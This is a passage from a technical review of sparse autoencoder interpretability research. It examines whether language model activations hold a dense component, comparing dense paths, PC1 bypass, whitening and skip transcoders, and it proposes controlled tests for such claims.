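This may be one reason why no one appears to have published a robust PCA of language model activations and compared it with an SAE. Engineers do split a model's weight matrices into sparse and low-rank parts to compress them, as Adomaityte and colleagues note, but that decomposes weights rather than activations. The idea that robust PCA reveals what SAEs miss therefore rests on an analogy between the two methods rather than an experiment. A direct comparison would take little compute, but by the rule above, a large low-rank part would prove little unless sparse data with the same covariance gave a smaller one.

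### A dense path always finds something to fit

Adding a linear path $UV^\top x$ to an SAE cannot raise the lowest error it can reach, because setting $U$ to zero gives back the original SAE. If the SAE's error is at all correlated with the activation, the best path lowers the error. This is true whether or not the activations contain a dense component, so a lower error with the path isn't evidence of one.

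The improvement can be large on purely sparse data. Suppose that an SAE lacks 1,000 features with perpendicular directions, each of which fires independently on one token in 1,000. On average one of them is active per token. Let the strength of feature $i$ be proportional to $1/\sqrt{i}$, so that its variance is proportional to $1/i$. The best path of rank $r$ captures the $r$ missing features with the most variance. Now suppose that a wider SAE learns the top 500 of the 1,000 features and still lacks the rest. The path then captures the following shares of the remaining error:

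| Rank of the path | All 1,000 features missing (%) | Top 500 learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.3 |
| 24 | 50 | 7 |
| 100 | 69 | 26 |

With rank 24, the path cuts the error in half in one case and by 7 per cent in the other, although the activations are the same and contain nothing dense. The variance it captures differs even more, by a factor of about 80, because the wider SAE leaves less error. If all 1,000 features had equal variance, rank 24 would capture only 2.4 per cent. The path captures more than that because the variance is uneven, as it is in every language model. Each increase in rank also captures a little more, so there is no natural rank at which to stop.

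The number of active latents has a similar effect. If the limit on active latents is low, an SAE drops features it has learned, and the path can pick some of them up. If the limit is high, the latents can become dense, as they did in Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs. The measured size of the dense component thus depends on the rank of the path, $\lambda$ in robust PCA, the number of active latents and the width of the dictionary, so a figure reported without those settings doesn't describe the model.

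Even the total error depends heavily on how good the dictionary is. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping every dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still lets it move by up to 37 degrees. These SAEs explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary ones, and scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). The unexplained share therefore rose from 15 to 21 per cent with no change in the activations, and that increase is larger than the entire dense part estimated for Gemma 2 9B.

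More flexible methods don't solve the problem. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which chooses its latents one after another, each time picking the direction that best explains what is left, explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When the features were crowded into fewer dimensions, it explained more variance but matched them even less well, because it was exploiting chance overlaps between directions. A linear path could similarly exploit uneven variance.

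### What the synthetic checks tested

Engels and colleagues checked their method on data whose composition they knew. They ran activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B through an SAE with about 16,000 latents and used the reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, as new activations. They then passed these through the SAE again and imitated each source of error separately. They switched off some latents to imitate missing features, added Gaussian noise to the input to imitate $\text{Dense}(x)$, and added Gaussian noise to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes.

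| | Estimated dense part | Estimated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Noise added to the output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

These are correlations across different amounts of noise. The method's estimates closely followed the amount of each kind of noise, and the two kinds were rarely mixed up in its estimates. This is the best evidence that the split into linear and nonlinear error is meaningful.

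However, a correlation shows only that an estimate rises with the true amount. An estimate that was always half the true value would still have a correlation of 1, so the correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the 3 per cent is accurate. The check was probably also easy to pass. Gaussian noise is usually equally strong in all directions, so a linear map can detect it in directions where the activations hardly vary. A dense component that shares its directions with the strongest features would be much harder to detect.

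The method failed on a second kind of artificial data. Engels and colleagues made each data point by summing about 100 random vectors from a set of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions. To imitate an SAE with missing features, they left some vectors out of the sum. Because the simulation had no noise or mistakes, the nonlinear error should have been zero however many vectors they left out. Instead, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together followed a parabola, lowest when an intermediate number of vectors was missing.

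The formula for noise that shares its directions with the signal predicts this shape. If missing features hold a share $f$ of the variance and are spread over the same directions as all the others, the variance explained is

$$1 - f(1-f)$$

This is a parabola with its minimum at $f = 1/2$, where a quarter of the variance counts as nonlinear error. An analyst using the method would attribute that quarter to the SAE's mistakes, although the SAE in this test makes none.

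Engels and colleagues argue that random vectors are a poor stand-in for real activations, and cite an experiment on GPT-2. In that experiment, reported in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved an activation in an early layer step by step towards a target and recorded when the model's final layer changed most sharply. The change should come in the first steps if the model processes the target like a natural activation.

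| Target | Average step of sharpest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Latents with matched firing rates and angles | 43.5 |
| Latents with matched firing rates only | 49.6 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 |

So the angles between directions matter, and random vectors don't reproduce them. In a second test, small changes to a real activation hardly affected GPT-2's final layer, but small changes to even the best artificial activations had more effect. Activations built from SAE latents imitate real ones better than random vectors do, but they are biased because they contain only what an SAE can represent, including its dense latents. They lack whatever the SAE always misses.

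### What a valid test would need

A valid test would run the same analysis on the real activations and on sparse data with the same covariance. Such data always exist. Let $x' = Df$ be any sparse sum of features whose covariance matrix $\Sigma'$ is invertible, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the real activations. Then

$$x'' = \Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma'^{-1/2}\,x' = \left(\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma'^{-1/2} D\right) f$$

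has exactly the covariance $\Sigma$. The sparse code $f$ hasn't changed, and only the directions in the dictionary are different. It follows that nothing computed from the covariance alone can distinguish dense activations from sparse ones. That rules out the principal components, their shares of the variance and the accuracy of the best rank-24 approximation.

Researchers could take $x'$ from a trained SAE, as Engels and colleagues did, but they would have to remove its dense latents first. Even then, the dictionary might contain a dense direction that training had added to many of its columns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator avoids this problem, and it can also make features correlated or hierarchical. Under its standard settings the most common features fire on up to 40 per cent of samples, which isn't strictly sparse, but users can lower that rate. They should also set aside tokens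 with massive activations before matching the covariance, because in a model where PC1 has 97 per cent of the variance, the matching would otherwise tilt nearly every artificial feature towards PC1.

A second control should be Gaussian data with the same covariance, which has no sparse structure. If a dense path improved an SAE much more on real activations than on the sparse control, that would be evidence of a dense component. Every comparison has to use the same type of SAE, with the same width and number of active latents. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data with many rare features, TopK SAEs found 43 per cent of the true directions, several times as many as the other types, so using the wrong type in a control could be badly misleading.

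Another control is to replace the language model with an untrained one, which would show whether a dense subspace comes from training. It would also guard against treating more interpretable latents as proof that a dense path has removed the right thing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on models with random weights can have latents that score about as well for interpretability as those from trained models.

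The fitted subspace should also be stable, but stability across random seeds alone is weak evidence of a dense component. Even on the sparse control, a path will tend towards the directions with the most variance on every run. A better test is to change the width, the rank and the number of active latents, because a real dense component should stay in the fitted subspace throughout. In the example with 1,000 missing features, the rank-24 path captures features 1 to 24 when the SAE lacks all 1,000, but features 501 to 524 after the SAE has learned the top 500, so the two subspaces share no directions.

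Any measure of overlap needs a baseline, because large subspaces overlap by chance. Delisle and Tan compared the subspaces spanned by PC1-aligned latents in SAEs with different seeds, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-2 the average overlap was 0.68, but random subspaces of that size would overlap by 0.59. In Pythia 6.9B the average was lower, at 0.27, but further above the 0.03 expected by chance. Even random subspaces are too easy a baseline to exceed, since uneven variance alone makes fitted subspaces agree. The overlap on the sparse control would be a fairer baseline.

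Another useful test is to predict each activation's position within the dense subspace from the latents outside it. If those latents predict it well, the dense part may be only the sum of small contributions from many features, and a different dictionary could absorb it. If they can't, the dense part may carry information of its own, or the SAE may be missing the features that explain it. Using latents from several SAEs would make missing features a less likely explanation. Paulo and Belrose found that latents with no counterpart in another run are often quite interpretable, so each SAE misses features that others learn.

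To find out whether the dense component is what SAEs fail to reconstruct, researchers need one further number. If $P$ projects onto the fitted subspace, the share of the error inside it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|P(x - \hat{x})\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ has to come from an ordinary SAE without the dense path. If the SAE's error were spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, a 24-dimensional subspace would contain about 1 per cent of it. A share of 30 per cent would mean that the SAE fails on this subspace in particular, while 1 per cent or less would mean that the error lies elsewhere, as it does for PC1, even if the model depends heavily on the subspace.

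This measure doesn't work for a diffuse component, which has no small subspace to project onto, so the Gaussian control matters most there. An SAE explains part of any noise. With 60 active latents and a dictionary of perpendicular directions and their opposites, it would explain about 13 per cent of noise spread evenly over Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions, and more if the noise were uneven. Engels and colleagues' second SAE explained 41 per cent of the nonlinear error, but only the excess over the result on Gaussian data with the same covariance would be evidence of sparse structure.

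## Does a separate dense path improve the sparse features?

A more practical test is to give the SAE a separate dense path, which doesn't require knowing what the SAE's error contains. If activations have a dense component that sparse latents represent badly, the path should free the latents to reconstruct the rest of the activation more accurately and make them easier to reproduce and interpret. The rank-24 path of Deng and colleagues brought gains of this kind. But an extra path can also help for reasons unrelated to dense structure, so we need to know whether the gains remain with a fair budget and suitable controls.

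### What counts as an equal budget

An SAE with 64 active latents describes each token with 64 numbers. Adding a rank-24 path raises this to 88, although L0 is still 64. To keep the number of active coefficients equal, the version with the path should have only 40 active latents. Deng and colleagues report their gains "at matched sparsity", which normally means matching only the number of active latents.

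The added parameters matter less, because the rank-24 path has only about as many as 24 extra latents would, in a dictionary of many thousands. For activations with $d$ entries, a path of rank $r$ has $2dr$ weights and each latent has about $2d$.

Counting a dense coefficient as equal to a sparse one puts the dense path at some disadvantage, because a sparse code also has to record which latents are active. Picking 64 out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits, or more than nine per latent. A dense coefficient doesn't need these bits because it always belongs to the same direction. But researchers can learn little about the model from a number that is nonzero on every token and may mix several variables. No way of weighting the two kinds of coefficient is clearly right, so it is best to report results both with and without the dense coefficients in the count.

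The comparison also needs a control with a dense path along a random direction, because any dense path gives the SAE an extra number per token and changes the data it trains on. If the random path improves the sparse features as much as a path along the supposed dense component does, the improvement doesn't depend on that component.

### Training an SAE without PC1

Delisle and Tan built the simplest possible dense path, which they call bypass. They subtract the PC1 part from every activation, train an SAE on what remains, and add the PC1 part back to the output:

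$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\, f\big((I - v_1 v_1^\top)(x - \bar{x})\big) + v_1 v_1^\top (x - \bar{x})$$

Here $v_1$ is the unit vector along PC1. The path carries one number per token, and PCA fixes its direction before training. In the table, matched latents are again those that recur across random seeds. The last column shows how much less the model's predictions degrade when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

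| Model | Top 50 latents matched, standard (%) | Top 50 matched, bypass (%) | Reduction in error outside PC1 (%) | Reduction in damage to predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 99.5 | 33.9 | 43.8 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 73 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 | 94.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 6 | 92 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4 | 95.5 | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87 | 93.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
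| Gemma 2 9B | 92 | 94.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Bypass greatly improves reproducibility where PC1 dominates, but it improves accuracy only slightly, except in Qwen. In most models, it reduces the damage to predictions by more than it reduces the error, perhaps because it restores PC1 exactly and the later layers are sensitive to PC1's value.

These SAEs had 64 active latents plus the PC1 coefficient, for a total of 65 numbers. When Delisle and Tan cut the latents to 63 to bring the total down to 64, 68 to 80 per cent of the accuracy gain remained in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and 99.4 per cent remained in Qwen. The extra number therefore accounts for less than a third of the gain in each model.

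The gain outside PC1 probably comes from latents that no longer have to represent PC1. In GPT-2, a standard SAE uses an average of 3.7 active latents per token for directions partly aligned with PC1. Bypass lowered FVU outside PC1 by 0.0031. Cutting the bypass SAE from 64 latents to 63 raised it by about 0.0008, so the gain is equivalent to about four latents. This is roughly what we would expect if the SAE used the freed latents for other features. Bypass frees many more latents in Qwen, especially on tokens with very large activations. Those few tokens account for two thirds of Qwen's improvement, and their error outside PC1 fell by 88 per cent.

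This is good evidence that a dense direction can cause reconstruction error elsewhere by using up latents, but the effect is modest in most models. Standard SAEs leave 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and with the bypass they still leave 11 to 28 per cent. A larger fixed subspace wouldn't be a good substitute for the latents either. When Delisle and Tan replaced the 64 latents with the 64 principal components after PC1, 34 to 74 per cent of that variance went unexplained.

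### Controls for the gain in reproducibility

Delisle and Tan ran the random-direction control on crosscoders and on DINOv2, a vision model, but not on their main language model SAEs. Crosscoders reconstruct two sets of activations with a shared dictionary. For four pairs of activation sets from Pythia 1.4B, bypassing PC1 raised the share of matched top latents from 3 or 4 per cent to between 83 and 93 per cent. With a random direction bypassed instead, the share was 1 to 3 per cent. For DINOv2, the unexplained share outside PC1 was 34.3 per cent with a standard SAE, 34.4 per cent with a random direction bypassed and 33.3 per cent with PC1 bypassed.

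A random direction is a weak control here, as it was for the ablations, and two other results are better evidence about the cause. In Pythia 160M, removing PC1 raised the share of matched top latents from 4 to 86 per cent, but removing the top 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 components gave between 74 and 90 per cent, with no upward trend. At the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, where PC1 has only 11 per cent of the variance, 96 per cent of the top latents matched without the bypass, and adding it lowered this to 92 per cent. The gain therefore depends on one direction with extreme variance. If the dense part had dozens of important dimensions, removing more of them should have brought further gains.

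Top latents can be reproducible without a dense path. Delisle and Tan excluded latents partly aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking of the standard SAEs, without changing the SAEs themselves, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 matched. The exclusion also worked about as well as bypass when they edited five latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are". In Pythia 1.4B, the success rate rose from 0 to 32 per cent with the exclusion and to 38 per cent with bypass. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the exclusion did slightly better than bypass.

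Results with an L1 penalty, which discourages an SAE from tiling PC1 with many latents, support the same conclusion. At the highest penalty weight in GPT-2, 94.9 per cent of the top latents matched without the bypass and 94.8 per cent with it. The error outside PC1 was still 1.5 per cent lower with the bypass, so the small gain in accuracy is separate from the large gain in reproducibility.

### Whether the latents become more useful

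Delisle and Tan found that bypass had mixed effects on interpretability. They again measured this by how well one language model predicts when a latent fires, using a description written by another model. For the 100 most important latents, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia 1.4B, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma 2 2B. Llama's PC1-aligned latents fire almost only at the start of a text, which is easy to describe, so bypass may have replaced simple latents with more complicated ones.

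For 100 randomly chosen latents, the score averaged over eight models fell by less than 0.01, whichever of the two language models wrote the descriptions. Bypass changed which latents count as important but didn't make the typical latent easier to interpret.

Delisle and Tan found that the bypass made almost no difference to probing. They trained classifiers on 20 latents for four text classification tasks, and the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose by 0.26 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to 0.65. But Deng and colleagues found better probing with their rank-24 path, one layer earlier in the same model. If a dense component explains their result, the important part must lie in directions other than PC1.

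### Whitening does much of the same without a dense path

Those other directions also vary a great deal, so the rank-24 path may help simply by removing variance that makes training harder. Whitening offers a way to check this. It rescales the activations so that every principal component has the same variance:

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \bar{x})$$

The columns of $E$ are the principal components, and $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of their variances. An SAE encodes $z$, and the inverse transformation returns its output to the original scale. No separate path bypasses the latents, so they still have to represent PC1 and every other direction.

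Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested data whitening on Pythia 160M and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer where Deng and colleagues placed their dense path. Averaged over both models, whitening raised the accuracy of single-latent classifiers from 75.4 to 80.9 per cent for TopK SAEs and from 75.7 to 81.2 per cent for ReLU SAEs. The variance explained fell by about four percentage points for both types. Better probing accuracy at this layer is therefore weak evidence for a dense component, since an SAE can achieve it without a dense path, even with worse reconstruction.

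The rank-24 path also improved targeted probe perturbation, a test of whether switching off the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class. Whitening greatly raised this score for ReLU SAEs, but not significantly for TopK SAEs. Deng and colleagues used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, so whitening doesn't clearly explain the improvement they got from the rank-24 path.

Sarawatula and Klindt attribute the gains to easier optimisation. In a simulation with two sparse features in two dimensions, the sparsest code for the raw data often used the wrong directions. After whitening, the sparsest codes were also closest to the true features. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) give another reason to think that the change is in training. Linear transformations before and after a TopK SAE don't let it express anything new, because its encoder and decoder can absorb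 them. This holds if the latents' directions can have any length, but many training methods fix the length at 1, and whitening then also affects which latents count as the strongest.

Delisle and Tan compared whitening and bypass directly, with 64 coefficients in total for each method. The table gives the FVU outside PC1.

| Model | Standard | Bypass | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.323 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
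| GPT-2 | 0.1365 | 0.1343 | 0.1343 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.2214 | 0.2188 | 0.2183 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.1975 | 0.1952 | 0.1999 |

Whitening matched or slightly beat the dense path in three of the four models. In Qwen, shrinking PC1 was enough to get the whole gain. Delisle and Tan added one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to every component's variance before rescaling, to avoid amplifying tiny variances. That amount is hundreds of times the average variance of Qwen's other components, so whitening left most of them in their original proportions and mainly shrank PC1, from 99.9 per cent of the variance to about a tenth.

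Bypass still has an advantage over whitening in Qwen because it reconstructs PC1 exactly, which avoids the rise in total error that whitening causes. But the cross-entropy was 2.465 with either method, so the model's predictions were equally good. In the image experiments, a purely sparse network with learned thresholds also matched DenSaE.

*Shaped SAEs* uses a method closer to whitening than to a dense path. In one version, Noroozi and colleagues keep the 1,536 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 directions that most affect the final layer and discard the rest. In another, they learn a linear transformation along with the dictionary. This learned version beat the available SAEs on SAEBench but improved only marginally on a second set of classification tasks. Here too, the latents became better for classification without any component bypassing them.

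### Skip transcoders

Some researchers have added dense paths for reasons unrelated to a dense component. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of a feedforward block from the block's input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear path to it:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

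With $k$ active latents, the sparse part can apply only a linear map of rank $k$ or less to any given token, whereas a feedforward block can apply one of much higher rank. The skip path makes up for this, and it can have full rank because the input and the target are different. In an ordinary SAE the input is also the target, so a full-rank path could copy the activation perfectly and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct. Deng and colleagues therefore needed a narrow path.

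To judge the dense path itself, we have to compare skip transcoders with plain transcoders, not SAEs. Paulo and colleagues trained both on Pythia 160M. With 32 active latents, replacing the block with a plain transcoder raised the model's cross-entropy by 1.23 per cent, compared with 0.73 per cent for a skip transcoder. The skip path also increased the variance explained at every layer tested, from 74 to 87 per cent in the best case. Scores for the latents' descriptions rose by 1 to 4 points, and probing accuracy by an average of about 2 points. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) later used skip transcoders because the path fixes the weaker reconstruction of plain ones.

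These gains are far from an equal-budget result. The path can pass up to 768 numbers per token, compared with 32 from the latents. They also don't show that the activations are dense. If the input is a sparse sum of features, $x = \sum_i w_i y_i$, then

$$W_{\text{skip}}\,x = \sum_i w_i\,(W_{\text{skip}}\,y_i)$$

is a sparse sum too. A skip path therefore helps wherever the block acts roughly linearly on features that the transcoder has no latents for, even if every feature is sparse. Paulo and colleagues also found that plain and skip transcoders had similar numbers of latents at each density. That differs from the rank-24 path, which removed most of the dense latents, although feedforward outputs may not contain the same dense directions as the residual stream.

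### A dense part that earlier tokens predict

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, base their dense path on the order of the tokens. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, although much of an activation, such as the topic of the passage, carries over from earlier tokens. Their method splits the activation at position $t$ into a predictable part and a new part:

$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$$

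Both parts use the same dictionary $D$. An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$, which doesn't have to be sparse, by averaging codes from earlier tokens with weights that depend on the current token. A standard TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the sparse new code $z_{n,t}$ from $x_t - D z_{p,t}$.

Although the predictable code could have any number of nonzero entries, the reconstruction barely improved. In Gemma 2 2B, the normalised squared error on web text was 0.139, the same as for a BatchTopK SAE. The error was lower than the BatchTopK SAE's on stories (0.139 against 0.152) and slightly higher on computer code (0.152 against 0.149). If the predictable part were what SAEs fail to reconstruct, giving it an unrestricted code should have reduced the error much more. But Lubana and colleagues did little tuning, and their path can use the current token only to choose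 among earlier ones.

The predictable part captures real structure. In stories, its codes were similar within an event and changed between events. In conversations, they separated the user's text from the assistant's. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable code scored 0.75 against the slowly changing half of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. Lubana and colleagues gave readable examples of the new part's latents but did not score these latents against those of ordinary SAEs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the sparse features improved.

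This structure is also dense in a different sense from the rank-24 component. Lubana and colleagues observed that the attention patterns and the similarities between predictable codes had very low rank within a text. If a story has four events and the predictable part stays nearly constant during each, four vectors are enough to describe that part. Another story may need four different vectors, so across many texts the predictable part need not lie in a small subspace. A sparse feature that stays active for a hundred tokens would produce the same pattern.

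*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence for such features. Adding a correction based on the strengths of an SAE's latents on earlier tokens reduced the error in its reconstruction of later tokens, but shuffled strengths brought no such improvement. When the correction used the previous token's strengths, most of its weights were positive, meaning that latents continued to contribute along their own directions. At least some of what earlier tokens predict can therefore be described with sparse latents, if the SAE retains their earlier strengths.

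How an activation splits into the two parts also depends on training. Lubana and colleagues found that the parts compete to explain the same activations. In Llama models with a TopK encoder, the new part often took over abruptly during training and left the predictable part unused. Switching to BatchTopK prevented this at the middle layer, but the new part still came to dominate at a layer about four fifths of the way through the model. They attribute this to the model discarding context it no longer needs to predict the next token.
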